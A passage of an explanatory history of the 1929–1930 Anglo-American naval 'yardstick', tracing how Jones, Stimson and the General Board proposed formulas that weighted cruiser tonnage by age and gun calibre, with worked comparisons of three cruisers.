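# The Anglo-American naval yardstick of 1929–1930: an attempt to weight cruiser tonnage by age and gun calibre

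## Why was tonnage not enough to compare the British and American cruiser fleets?

The naval yardstick was a formula that the American and British governments tried to agree on in 1929 to settle a dispute about cruisers. It would have converted each ship's tonnage into a figure for its fighting value, with discounts for age and smaller guns, so that two fleets of quite different ships could count as equal. The treaty the two governments signed in London in April 1930 contains no such formula. The idea grew out of a decade in which diplomats had limited navies by weight, a method that worked tolerably well for battleships but failed for cruisers.

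### What a cruiser did, and how negotiators measured it

A cruiser was a fast warship, smaller than a battleship and usually larger than a destroyer. The British naval theorist Julian Corbett wrote in 1911 that the battle fleet wins command of the sea and cruisers exercise it. According to a 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article that starts from Corbett's distinction, cruisers scouted for the battle fleet and helped break up torpedo attacks on it. Away from the fleet, they hunted enemy merchant ships and protected their own side's. Much of this work called for speed and numbers more than heavy guns, and Corbett expected that the better a navy's cruisers suited the war on trade, the weaker each one would be in a fight.

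Negotiators compared warships by standard displacement. The 1922 Washington treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines this as the weight, in long tons of 2,240 pounds, of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, provisions and fresh water but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare water for the boilers). The oil that ships carried for long voyages therefore did not count towards a navy's tonnage, though the weight of the larger hulls needed to hold it did.

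Calibre is the bore diameter of a gun. Cruisers were divided by calibre into 8-inch cruisers, usually of 10,000 tons, and 6-inch cruisers, which were usually smaller. A category is a class of warship, such as cruisers or destroyers, with its own tonnage limit. The 1922 treaty did not define a cruiser. The official print of the 1930 treaty at the National Library of New Zealand defines it as a surface warship, other than a capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) or aircraft carrier, of more than 1,850 tons or with a gun above 5.1 inches. This definition covered ships of 2,000 tons as well as ships of 10,000 tons.

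### The Washington limits and the gap they left

In July 1921 President Harding invited the other naval powers to a conference in Washington, largely to save money. Navies were the largest item of national spending in both post-war Japan and the United States, according to Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*. That summer the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, began the first official search for a "yardstick" for limiting navies. He asked the General Board, the panel of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, to provide one. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, found the request in the Navy's papers. The Board chose tons of capital ships, which it regarded as the ultimate measure of naval power, and proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes cut the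 figures roughly in half but kept tonnage as the measure.

The treaty that followed, signed in February 1922, set these totals:

| | Capital ships (tons, after replacement) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Tonnage was a fair measure for battleships because their main job was to fight other battleships. Even so, the negotiators did not apply it strictly. The treaty initially let Britain keep 22 capital ships of 580,450 tons and the United States 18 of 500,650. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, judges that the fleets Hughes proposed, which had a similar gap, would have been about equal in combat because the American ships were newer and more modern in design.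 In effect, the plan discounted British tonnage for age, though without a written rate.

The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (HM Stationery Office, 1924) did not limit the total number or tonnage of cruisers, so a navy could build as many as it could pay for. Its only limits on cruisers, in Articles XI and XII, applied to each ship, which could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun above 8 inches.

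The omission was deliberate. Hughes had wanted to extend the capital-ship ratios to the smaller classes. Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, objected that Britain's need for cruisers came from its colonies and trade and had nothing to do with how many cruisers other navies owned. France also wanted a free hand, mainly to stay ahead of Italy. Hall points out that the question was also easy to put off, because most of the navies still had more small ships from the war than they could comfortably man.

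Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, accepted an American figure of 450,000 tons for vessels auxiliary to the battle fleet. The Americans took this as consent to equality in cruisers generally, but Balfour had meant only the ships that sailed with the battle fleet, not the cruisers that patrolled the trade routes.

Navies built up to the treaty's limit on individual ships, and its framers do not seem to have expected this. Naval Gazing (2018) traces the limit to an existing British design, the Hawkins class, which Hall lists at 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the 10,000-ton, 8-inch "treaty cruiser" became a type that no navy could do without, although the fighting of 1914–1918 had given European navies no reason to want one.

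### Two navies with different needs

American officers wanted "a navy second to none", a phrase from the U.S. Naval Institute's *American Naval Policy* (1928). They planned for a possible war with Britain in the Atlantic and another with Japan in the western Pacific. They had too few places to refuel in the Pacific, and Article XIX of the Washington treaty made this worse by barring the United States from building new bases or fortifications on most of its Pacific islands, with Hawaii the main exception. The General Board had opposed that article.

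A cruiser without bases needs a big hull to carry its fuel. According to the 1931 article, Britain could use a 6,500-ton cruiser efficiently where the United States needed one of 9,000 tons or more, solely because it lacked fuelling stations along the main trade routes. Since a ship of that size could carry 8-inch guns, there was little reason to give it smaller ones.

Britain's merchant fleet was a further argument for the larger gun. The General Board reckoned that Britain had five times as many large merchant ships suitable for wartime conversion to cruisers as the United States, and the Washington treaty allowed owners to stiffen the decks of such ships in peacetime for guns of up to 6 inches. An 8-inch cruiser outranged any ship armed this way, but a 6-inch cruiser might not. The Board's officers therefore saw the 8-inch type as a partial answer to British advantages that no naval treaty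 would count.

Britain, by contrast, lacked enough cruisers, and larger ones would not have helped much because each could still be in only one place. Small cruisers could work without trouble from its naval bases, which the American news magazine TIME described as being "in every quarter of the globe". According to Hall, the Admiralty (the department that ran the Royal Navy) wanted 45 cruisers to guard the roughly 80,000 miles of trade routes on which Britain depended. About 12 of those would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, leaving 33 at sea, or roughly one for every 2,500 miles. The battle fleet needed another 25, at five cruisers for every three battleships, which brought the total to 70.

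Hall thinks the Admiralty's calculation was less solid than the Admiralty made it look. Submarines had nearly starved Britain in the war, and the answer to them was destroyers rather than cruisers. British building also did not match the argument for small ships. Of the fourteen cruisers that Britain began in the five years after the Washington treaty, thirteen were of the full 10,000 tons and the other was of 8,300. All of them had 8-inch guns, so American officers had some reason to be suspicious when the same government proposed to restrict that type. The British reply had some logic, though. If a treaty set a single tonnage total for all cruisers, every navy would build the largest ship allowed, and Britain would have to follow at great cost or send weaker ships to meet stronger ones.

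### Geneva, 1927

President Coolidge called a conference to close the gap, and it opened at Geneva on 20 June 1927. France and Italy declined to take part, leaving Britain, the United States and Japan. The governments had done almost no diplomatic groundwork, so each delegation first heard the others' plans in the opening session.

Hugh Gibson, the ambassador who led the American delegation, proposed extending the Washington ratio of 5:5:3 to the smaller classes of ship, with a single limit on total cruiser tonnage for each navy. Papers Past's *Three Proposals*, a press report from the opening day, gives the limits as 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Each navy could build whatever cruisers it liked within its limit.

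The British plan set no limit on total cruiser tonnage. It divided cruisers into two classes, applied the Washington ratio only to the 10,000-ton, 8-inch ships, and let each country decide how many smaller ones it needed. Admiral Hilary Jones, the American naval delegate, pressed the British to state their needs. He calculated that the 70 to 75 cruisers they had in mind would total 600,000 tons, twice the upper American figure. The General Board regarded any limit above 400,000 tons as no limit.

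The British government disliked that number. On 27 July, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that the chief British delegate had never mentioned 600,000 tons, according to the record of parliamentary debates, Hansard (1927). Both men may have been right, because the British claim was for a number of ships, and their total tonnage depended on how large they were. A fleet of 75 cruisers totalling 600,000 tons would average 8,000 tons per ship. By the American reading that Hall reports, the last British proposal at Geneva would have provided 70 cruisers on only 426,000 tons. Twelve large cruisers would have taken up 120,000 tons, and 58 small ones the other 306,000, or about 5,300 tons each. The American Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, had collected other British totals ranging from 462,000 to 596,000 tons.

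On the American side, Jones raised his ceiling to 400,000 tons on 5 July as a final concession, but insisted on the right to build twenty-five 10,000-ton cruisers within it. This was more than the eighteen large cruisers then planned. Kellogg had not known of the claim, and Gibson later denied in open session that his delegation had made it. On 6 July the British formally announced their requirement of seventy cruisers.

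In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates reached a compromise that would have limited cruisers and destroyers to a combined total of 500,000 tons and held Britain to twelve 8-inch ships. Beatty told a Cabinet committee that the tonnage for small cruisers and destroyers was too low, and that the Admiralty would not accept American parity in every class of ship. The Cabinet recalled its delegates for consultations.

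Gibson used the pause to restate what his side would not give up. In his telegram of 19 July, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State*, he insisted on a low total, only slightly above what Britain already had in service and under construction, and on no limit on ship size that would rule out an efficient battery of 8-inch guns. TIME's *Limitations Deadlock*, from the same summer, reported that the two delegations could agree on 450,000 tons of cruisers but not on how to divide them among ships of different sizes. That figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's ceiling of 400,000, and the total was probably less settled than TIME reported. But the article does show that even if the delegates had compromised on tonnage, they would still have disagreed about what to build with it. The conference closed on 4 August with nothing signed.

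### The American programme of 1929

After Geneva, the General Board and Congress moved to build cruisers. By February 1929 the United States had 33 built, building or authorised, 23 of them with 8-inch guns. Braisted puts the whole force, once complete, at just over 300,000 tons, about what the Americans had proposed for both navies in 1927. The nearest full count of the British fleet is from 1926, so the comparison below is rough.

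| Cruiser fleet | Ships | Tons | Average tons per ship | 10,000-ton, 8-inch ships, including authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire, 1926 (Hall) | 63 | 380,670 | about 6,040 | 13 |
| United States, 1926 (Hall) | 40 | 334,560 | about 8,360 | 8 |
| United States, programme of February 1929 (Braisted) | 33 | just over 300,000 | about 9,100 | 23 |

In the middle row, the American cruiser fleet of 1926 has 88 per cent of the British tonnage. But the United States had built no cruisers during the war. Apart from ten ships of the Omaha class, completed between 1923 and 1925, and the new 10,000-ton ships, its total consisted of vessels from before 1914. According to a cable in the National Library of New Zealand's *Disarmament Conference*, Jones admitted at Geneva that the British were much stronger in comparatively new cruisers. By 1929 the old ships had evidently dropped out of the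 American count, since 23 new ships and ten Omahas make 33. The American total had fallen by seven ships and some 30,000 tons, even though the actual fleet was growing much stronger.

Total tonnage left out the ships' guns and numbers as well as their age. Chamberlain illustrated this problem in the Commons in July 1927 by supposing that one country had ten cruisers of 10,000 tons and another had twenty of 5,000. Their tonnage would be equal, but he thought most naval experts would expect the ten to beat the twenty in a fight. He concluded that a country that had to spread its tonnage over small ships would have "nominal parity but real inequality". He was arguing for Britain and chose an example that suited its case. On a trade route, where a cruiser is useful because it is present, the twenty could watch twice as many places as the ten. The twenty might even win a gun battle, since 6-inch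 guns fired two to three times as fast as 8-inch guns and could do more damage at close range.

Any simple unit therefore favoured one country over the other. A limit on the number of ships would have favoured the country with larger ships. The Americans proposed a limit on total tonnage, with each navy free to choose its ships, but the British rejected it for the reason Chamberlain gave. Separate limits for 8-inch and 6-inch cruisers would at least have compared similar ships, but the General Board opposed any such division because it expected the United States to end up with small ships it did not want.

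During the Geneva talks the British Cabinet had declared that it did not dispute the American claim to parity. But until Gibson proposed a weighted formula in April 1929, neither government had a way to work out how many 6-inch cruisers would match the 23 large ones in the American programme.

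## Where did the idea of a weighted formula come from?

Admiral Hilary Jones, who had argued the American case against the British at Geneva, seems to have proposed the earliest recorded version of the cruiser formula in February 1929. At a meeting in the State Department, he suggested a formula that would give 6-inch cruisers a "strategic value" relative to a standard ship, the 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser. Braisted, who quotes the suggestion, explains that it appealed because the American programme and the existing British cruisers seemed able to fit under 300,000 tons, the ceiling that the United States had proposed in 1927.

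The American programme already came to about that figure. If the British fleet was still about as large as in 1926, the formula would have had to discount its tonnage by roughly a fifth. Britain could then keep its many small ships and the United States its large ones, while both governments announced a low and equal total. A year later, Jones told the American delegation in London that the yardstick was meant only to deal with specific programmes at a particular time, which suggests that he never thought of it as a general theory of naval power.

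Much of the Navy Department apparently knew nothing of this. The outgoing Secretary of the Navy, Curtis Wilbur, advised the State Department to put off any new commitment until the naval conference due in 1931. Braisted found no sign that anyone told the General Board about the formula before Hugh Gibson presented it in Geneva.

### Gibson's speech of 22 April

Herbert Hoover took up disarmament soon after becoming president in March 1929, although his predecessor, Coolidge, told him he doubted that talks on parity would make much headway. Gibson, an old friend, stayed with Hoover at the White House. According to Fanning, they discussed disarmament after morning games of medicine ball and based their proposals on what State Department officials and naval officers had discussed in February. Little of this seems to have reached the press. TIME's *National Affairs Again Disarmament*, from that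 spring, described Gibson as "hoping for much, expecting nothing" and the United States as waiting for Britain to make the next move.

Gibson spoke on 22 April to the Preparatory Commission, the League of Nations body that was drafting a general disarmament treaty. A cable in Papers Past's *Naval Tonnage* described the session as more important than any the commission had held before. But Gibson's proposal was cautious, and the formula was not the main part of it. He began by defending the existing method of limiting tonnage by category, according to the text reprinted in Hoover's *The President's News Conference* (1929). The Americans still considered this the "simplest, fairest, and most practical method", even if it did not measure strength exactly.

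Some other delegations would not accept that method unmodified, so Gibson offered to start from a French compromise. Each country would receive a total tonnage, divide it among categories of ship, and could then move an agreed percentage from one category to another. Gibson accepted only the French method and left all the figures to a later conference.

Gibson then raised the formula as a possible supplement to this or any other scheme. If the other governments thought it desirable, the United States would "give consideration" to a way of estimating "equivalent tonnage", meaning a ship's tonnage adjusted for its fighting value. He said that it might take account of factors "such as" age, unit displacement (the size of each ship) and the calibre of the guns. He gave no weights and did not use the word "yardstick". Fanning's summary of the speech adds "perhaps speed" to the factors, but Gibson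 did not mention speed.

Much of the rest of the speech was about why navies needed ships. Gibson argued that naval needs are relative, because what one country requires depends chiefly on the size of other countries' fleets. He thought that working from "absolute naval needs" would leave every country free to build and would probably lead to competition. This mattered for the formula, which could only compare one fleet with another and could not be used to assess the British claim to a fixed number of cruisers for the trade routes. Gibson also said that his government needed "no exact balance of ships and guns", only a common-sense agreement between friends. The remark is odd in a speech proposing a more exact way to balance them, and it suggests that he and Hoover cared more about restarting the talks than about the measurement.

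### Hoover's remarks and the commission's adjournment

The next day, Hoover gave the formula a much larger role, telling reporters on background that he and Henry Stimson, the new Secretary of State, believed the key to reducing armaments "was to find a new formula". He called tonnage one of "five or six factors" and said that it did not represent the fighting strength of ships. He thought that general agreement was impossible on tonnage alone, so further progress depended on finding another basis. He also objected to the word "compromise", arguing that nobody was giving way because the governments were looking for a new basis for discussion and American parity was not in question.

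Within two days the formula had gone from an optional supplement to the condition for any progress, perhaps partly because Gibson and Hoover had different audiences. Gibson was speaking to delegations that had spent years defending their own methods, while Hoover had to reassure American newspapers that he was not retreating from parity.

The British reaction was friendly but noncommittal. Lord Cushendun, the British delegate, welcomed the proposal at once. According to Fanning, he had known it was coming because Gibson and a colleague had met secretly with Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office. On 24 April, Sir Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons that the government had noted the "new criteria" with much interest and valued the "greater elasticity" that they might allow. Hansard records that a Labour member, Joseph Kenworthy, complained that this contained "nothing definite as to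 acceptance", but Gibson had not made a specific offer that the government could accept.

The commission never debated the formula. In early May, the Japanese delegate, Sato, asked it to postpone the naval clauses until the governments concerned had studied the American suggestion in detail. Cushendun supported him, and Gibson cabled Washington that the commission had adjourned.

It is unclear how much the British knew by then. TIME reported that neither Britain nor Japan had asked for "so much as a peek" at the formula before the adjournment, and that American naval experts in Geneva passed a copy to William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, four days later. But the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1929) carried a report of 30 April in which British officials said that Washington had already supplied enough unpublished detail for talks to begin. Whatever Bridgeman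 received probably did not include the numbers, because in May the Foreign Office was still suggesting ways to compare the American figures with the Admiralty's, and in July the British prime minister was still asking for the American proposal.

### Who thought of it?

TIME reported that Hoover had "personally devised" the method, which it described as an algebraic formula. This is the weakest of the claims to authorship, because Jones had made his suggestion before Hoover took office. Hoover himself told the press that the search for a formula was the view of "Mr. Stimson and the rest of us". He did have a hand in the speech, since Gibson agreed the text with him before delivering it.

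The case for Jones rests mainly on the words he used in February, which Braisted quotes. Jones also tentatively claimed credit himself in February 1930, when he said, after Stimson had remarked on the futility of the yardstick, that he might have originated the concept. People do not usually claim credit for an idea when their superiors are giving it up, so his claim is probably some evidence. Even so, Braisted thinks that Jones "probably did not invent" the yardstick, and that he contributed the flexibility, advice and prestige that helped get it adopted.

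Fanning's account is harder to reconcile with Jones being the inventor. In it, Jones attends the February meeting without objecting to the idea, then in April privately calls Gibson's proposal "a mess", which Fanning finds surprising. But Jones complained that the proposal was only a method of approach and contained no quantities. If he had suggested one particular comparison, between 6-inch and 8-inch cruisers, he might well have disliked seeing it turned into a general offer to consider age, size and calibre that gave no figures.

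The general idea goes back at least to Hughes's request for a "yardstick" in 1921. Most likely, Jones supplied the comparison between the two types of cruiser, and Hoover and Gibson widened it and made it American policy. Who added age to the list between February and April is uncertain.

### Dawes keeps the experts apart

The British general election that spring brought in a Labour government under Ramsay MacDonald, who wanted an agreement. Hoover's new ambassador in London was Charles Dawes, a former vice president. On 18 June, Dawes gave a speech to the Society of Pilgrims, an Anglo-American dining club, about how the two governments should agree on a formula.

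Dawes had cleared the speech in advance. He reported in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State* that Hoover and Stimson had authorised its propositions. He spent two hours with MacDonald, who asked for two minor changes. He also went through the text with the Japanese ambassador and with Arthur Henderson, the British Foreign Secretary, and both approved it.

Dawes thought experts could work out a way to value ships, but he doubted that experts from different countries could do it together, because of how naval officers were trained. According to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, he said in his speech that an officer's whole career taught him to think of his navy in terms of victory and to strive for a superior fleet, never an equal one. The Thames Star's *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* (1929) quotes his forecast for a joint commission of naval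 experts: "I personally should expect a failure to agree."

He therefore proposed a different order of work:

1. Each government would separately ask its own naval experts for a definition of the yardstick.
2. A committee of statesmen would compare the definitions and settle on a compromise, taking more naval advice if they needed it.
3. The same statesmen would write the final agreement, in terms that an ordinary person could understand.

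This was a sensible response to Geneva, where Jones had been a delegate. It also fitted Stimson's recent agreement with the British ambassador in Washington that civilian leaders, not naval officers, should handle the negotiations. But it meant the yardstick would no longer be a neutral measurement that could show which side was right. Dawes called a compromise between the national definitions "inevitable", so he expected the final weights to come from bargaining. Such a formula might still be useful, since the two sides would be bargaining over a few numbers instead of whole fleets.

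The Spectator (1929) agreed that naval officers could not compromise without failing in their professional duty, and thought politicians much too timid to ignore their expert advisers. If so, excluding the officers from the talks would not remove their disagreements. The *New York Times* correspondent in Washington wrote, in a cable that appears in Papers Past's *Progress Towards Disarmament*, that the "so-called yardstick" still needed considerable clarification before people in the countries concerned could understand it.

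Dawes was still defending his method in November, when, according to The Spectator, he said that the governments had narrowed a dispute over a total of 2,400,000 tons to "a minor matter of 30,000 tons", and that talks led by experts would have produced no agreement. The comparison probably exaggerates the progress. If the larger figure was the combined tonnage of the two navies, more than half of it was battleships and aircraft carriers, which the 1922 treaty had already settled.

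### The principles of July

At the end of June, Dawes passed on a Foreign Office idea from May for a meeting much like the kind he had warned against. Each side would send a "naval mathematician", preferably without rank, and the two would secretly compare their figures to see how far apart the governments were. They would not have to agree on anything, which may be why Dawes was willing to suggest Brussels as a discreet place to meet. MacDonald was also willing.

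MacDonald went further on 8 July, in a handwritten letter that Dawes cabled to Washington. He adopted the American proposal that an agreed yardstick should measure parity. He then asked for an American naval officer to bring a proposal to London and settle the elements of the yardstick with a British officer. He expected little trouble after that.

Stimson declined to send anyone yet. In his reply of 11 July, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (State Department, 1929), he warned that this shortcut might cause conflict within and between the two navy departments. He wanted the governments to agree on principles before the experts worked on the figures. There may also have been no single American formula to send, since Jones and the General Board later produced different weights.

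Stimson's main principle was that the yardstick should count only displacement, guns and age. He left out protection, speed and habitability as "entirely relative to the other factors". He did not explain this, but presumably he reasoned that armour and engines are part of a ship's tonnage, so a count of tons already includes them. He added that the three elements might deserve different weights in different categories, and that nobody expected "a mathematical nicety". He also wanted each navy to be able to transfer some tonnage between categories, with the yardstick as the rate of exchange.

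In his next letter, which Dawes received on 18 July, MacDonald did not take up the three elements. He confirmed that a yardstick would settle parity in cruisers, but for destroyers and submarines he defined parity as equal gross tonnage, with no weighting. "We can do little now without the yardstick," he wrote, and he hoped the Americans were hurrying it.

In a longer State Department telegram in the last week of July, Stimson proposed the new 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as the standard, as Jones had in February, and a life of 20 years for cruisers. The two sides would compare their fleets as they would stand in 1936 rather than in 1929. Stimson thought this would suit the British better. It would also simplify the calculation, since many older cruisers would have reached the age limit by then and would not need a value. With these points settled, he wrote, the only technical questions left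 would be the discounts for age and gun calibre. The size of the individual ship, which Gibson had listed in April as a factor to weigh, had apparently dropped out, and displacement was now just the tonnage to which the discounts applied.

Under the chosen standard, a new 8-inch cruiser would count in full and a 6-inch cruiser for less. Britain had far more of the smaller type, so the less each one counted, the more of them Britain could keep within an equal total. In the bargaining, this gave the British a reason to rate their own small cruisers low and the Americans a reason to rate them high.

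Stimson's telegram separated what he thought the two governments had agreed from what they still had to settle. Together with MacDonald's letters, it gives this picture:

| American proposal | British position in late July 1929 |
|---|---|
| Equal fighting strength in each category | Agreed |
| A yardstick to compare cruisers | Agreed |
| Separate weights for other categories, where needed | MacDonald wanted plain tonnage for destroyers and submarines |
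| Displacement, guns and age as the only elements | Still open |
| The new 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as the standard | Still open |
| A life of 20 years for cruisers, 16 for destroyers and 13 for submarines | Still open |
| Comparison of the fleets as at 1936 | Still open |

Fanning writes that MacDonald "generally agreed" with the American proposals that summer. The proposals Fanning lists are parity, the scrapping of destroyers and submarines, a delay in replacing battleships, and the age limits. This is reasonable evidence that MacDonald accepted the 20-year life, but much weaker evidence that he accepted the three elements or the standard ship.

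## How did the formulas work?

When Stimson told London in July that a yardstick should count only displacement, guns and age, the Navy Department already had a formula based on those three elements. The Americans had taken two months to develop it. According to Hall, Gibson had told Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office in April that a formula was "ready in the President's safe", but Hall found no basis for this claim. In late June Gibson had to tell Craigie that Hoover had sent the yardstick back to the Navy Department for "certain repairs and modifications".

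The real formulas date from that summer. Each multiplies a ship's tonnage by one or more factors to give its equivalent tonnage. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the factors was hard.

### Jones's formula

On 14 June Hoover wrote to Charles Francis Adams, the Secretary of the Navy, with some questions for him to put to Admiral Jones in confidence. As Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, describes the letter, Hoover wanted one yardstick based on categories of ship and another based on displacement, age and gun calibre. He also wanted to know how many cruisers would "exactly" constitute parity. Jones replied within days, in a memorandum that Hall dates to 18 June. He did not give an exact number of cruisers, but he did recommend a formula:

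E = D × A × G

E is what Jones called battle efficiency, which amounts to the ship's equivalent tonnage. D is its displacement in tons, A is the age factor and G is the gun factor.

Jones set an age limit of twenty years and assumed that a cruiser lost 2 per cent of its original battle efficiency each year through deterioration. The age factor for a ship n years old is therefore A = 1 − 0.02n, which gives 1 for a new ship, 0.80 at ten years and 0.60 at twenty. This matches Braisted, who gives Jones's figure at twenty years as 60 per cent. Losing 2 per cent of the remaining efficiency each year would leave about 67 per cent.

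Braisted also reports that Jones expected cruisers to deteriorate "a good deal more rapidly toward the end" of their lives, which does not fit a flat rate. Jones may have used a flat rate to keep the sums simple.

For guns, Jones set G at 1.00 for an 8-inch cruiser and 0.96 for a 6-inch cruiser. He gave two reasons for this very small discount. One was the rate of fire. Crews worked 6-inch guns by hand, while 8-inch guns needed power machinery, and Jones held that the smaller guns fired fast enough to deliver the same weight of shell. For shells of the same shape and material, weight rises with the cube of the calibre, so an 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one. A 6-inch gun would therefore have to fire about 2.4 times as fast as an 8-inch gun, which is plausible because the usual estimate is two to three times as fast.

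Jones's other reason was that the 6-inch gun was as effective as the 8-inch at normal battle ranges. If both reasons were right, the gun factor should arguably have been 1.00. It was 4 per cent lower, presumably to allow for the 8-inch gun's longer reach, which mattered only when ships fought at a distance.

Jones had fought for the 8-inch cruiser at Geneva, yet he now rated the 6-inch cruiser highly. Braisted explains that Jones was warning his own government not to underestimate the value of small cruisers to a country with as many bases as Britain. But a high gun factor also suited a navy that wanted 8-inch guns, because it could choose them without giving up much tonnage. Suppose a treaty allowed each side 100,000 equivalent tons of new cruisers. With G at 0.96, a navy could build ten 10,000-ton, 8-inch ships or about 104,000 tons of 6-inch ships, so choosing the larger guns would mean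 giving up about 4,000 tons. With G at 0.60, the alternative would be about 167,000 tons of 6-inch ships, and choosing the larger guns would mean giving up about 67,000 tons.

Under Jones's formula, a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would count as 9,600 tons, so the United States would save only 400 tons by accepting the weaker armament. In a telegram of September 1929, the U.S. State Department told Dawes that the General Board saw no advantage in putting 6-inch guns on 10,000-ton ships, and that any 6-inch cruisers the Navy did accept should be about 7,000 tons.

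### Stimson's formula by size

Hall's account of Jones's memorandum omits the formula and describes only Jones's complaints about the shortage of modern American cruisers and overseas bases. Hall concludes that Stimson devised a yardstick himself because the Navy had offered no helpful ideas. But Jones had supplied a formula, so either Stimson had not seen it or he wanted one that could also compare cruisers with destroyers.

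Stimson sent his version to Adams on 9 July. It valued each ton by the size of the ship, not its age or guns, in steps of 10 per cent. The three groups were destroyers, cruisers of up to 5,000 tons, and cruisers of 5,000 to 10,000 tons.

It is not certain whether a ton of large cruiser counted for more or less than a ton of smaller ship. In Hall's wording, a ton of large cruiser was worth 90 per cent of a ton of small cruiser, and a ton of small cruiser 90 per cent of a ton of destroyer. But in his example, an 8,100-ton cruiser equals 9,000 tons of small cruisers or 10,000 tons of destroyers, which makes the large cruiser worth more per ton. The example is probably right, because later that month Stimson took the new 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as the standard and proposed discounts from it for age and smaller guns.

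On that reading, a ton of small cruiser would count as 0.90 tons of large cruiser, and a ton of destroyer as 0.81. The counted tonnage would also jump just above 5,000 tons. A 5,000-ton cruiser would count as 4,500 tons, while a 5,100-ton cruiser would count in full, so 100 extra tons of ship would add 600 tons to the count.

The General Board rejected the scheme within a week, mainly because destroyers and cruisers did different work. By then Stimson had moved on, in his State Department telegram of 11 July, to the three elements that Jones had used.

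### The General Board's formula

Adams had already asked the Board about a yardstick on 31 May. In June it replied that probably nobody could calculate a ship's combat value accurately. If the government insisted on a formula, the Board wanted it to include only displacement and age. According to Price, the Board thought any other factors would bring only "complexity and disagreement on evaluation". Braisted adds that the Board considered age easy to understand but thought the weights for both age and guns were subjective, since they depended on whatever values someone chose.

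The Board's report of 1 August kept to this position. For comparing cruisers it recommended

E = D × A, with A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

where n is again the ship's age in years and K is a constant that sets how steeply the value falls. A larger K means a gentler decline. There is no gun factor, so a new 6-inch cruiser and a new 8-inch cruiser of the same tonnage have the same value.

Price mentions that the Board supplied a table of values for A and K but does not reproduce it. The value of K for cruisers can be inferred from Braisted, who reports that the Board put a cruiser's value at one half after twenty years. At that age (n − 2)(n + 7) is 18 × 27, or 486, so K must be twice that, or 972, for A to equal 0.5. The Board's need for a table suggests that K may have varied, perhaps with the length of life assumed for each type of ship.

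With K at 972, a ship loses value faster as it ages. The discount is zero at age two. The formula gives a brand-new ship a value slightly above 1, but the Board presumably counted ships of up to two years old as new. A ship loses one sixth of its original value between the ages of two and eleven, and another third over the next nine years. The yearly loss rises from about 1 per cent in the third year to about 4.5 per cent in the twentieth.

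| Age in years | Age factor, Jones | Age factor, General Board (K = 972) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Price does not give the Board's reason for choosing a curve. A curve matches the way most machinery ages, with little trouble in the early years and more repairs later. It also matches the remark about faster decline "toward the end" that Braisted attributes to Admiral Jones, though Braisted may have merged Jones's views with the Board's.

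The Board's formula gives a ship a higher age factor than Jones's until the ship is between fifteen and sixteen years old, and a lower one after that. This matters because the two navies had built their ships at different times. In 1936, the year Stimson proposed for the comparison, the ten American cruisers of the Omaha class would be eleven to thirteen years old and the 8-inch ships much younger. Many of the British cruisers dated from the war and would be close to twenty.

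### Three cruisers in 1936

Comparing three ships shows how the formulas differ. The first is a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, completed in 1930. The second is an Omaha-class cruiser with 6-inch guns, completed in 1923. Price gives the class's displacement as 7,500 tons, but the Board's totals that September add up only if each ship displaced 7,050 tons. The third is a 4,200-ton British cruiser with 6-inch guns, completed in 1917.

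| Ship | Age in 1936 | Jones: D × A × G | General Board: D × A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch cruiser | 6 | 10,000 × 0.88 × 1.00 = 8,800 | 10,000 × 0.9465 = 9,465 |
| Omaha | 13 | 7,050 × 0.74 × 0.96 = 5,008 | 7,050 × 0.7737 = 5,454 |
| British cruiser | 19 | 4,200 × 0.62 × 0.96 = 2,500 | 4,200 × 0.5453 = 2,290 |

By plain tonnage, the 8-inch cruiser equals 2.4 of the British ships. Jones's formula raises this to 3.5 and the Board's to 4.1. The Board's formula has no discount for guns, but it gives the higher figure because its age factor for a nineteen-year-old ship is much lower.

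For the Omaha, the Board's result is 446 tons above Jones's. Slightly more than half of the difference comes from the Board's smaller reduction for age, and the rest from its omission of the gun factor. For the British cruiser, the Board's age factor takes off 314 tons more than Jones's, but omitting the gun factor adds back 104.

The Board's formula gives both American ships a higher value than Jones's does, and the old British ship a lower one. In a negotiation for equal totals, this would put the Board's own country at a disadvantage, because Britain could keep more of its old cruisers and the Americans would use up their share sooner. Leaving out the gun factor helped the United States, because any new 6-inch cruisers that Britain built would then count in full.

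### How much the weights matter

Almost all the discount in Jones's formula comes from age. On the Omaha, the age factor takes off 1,833 tons and the gun factor only another 209. On the British cruiser, they take off 1,596 and 104 tons. The delegates at Geneva had quarrelled over the size of ships and their guns, but a gun factor of 0.96 makes little difference to the result. Almost any formula meant to reconcile the two fleets through their guns would have needed a much lower gun factor.

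The table below keeps Jones's age factors and changes only G. The 8-inch cruiser stays at 8,800 equivalent tons throughout.

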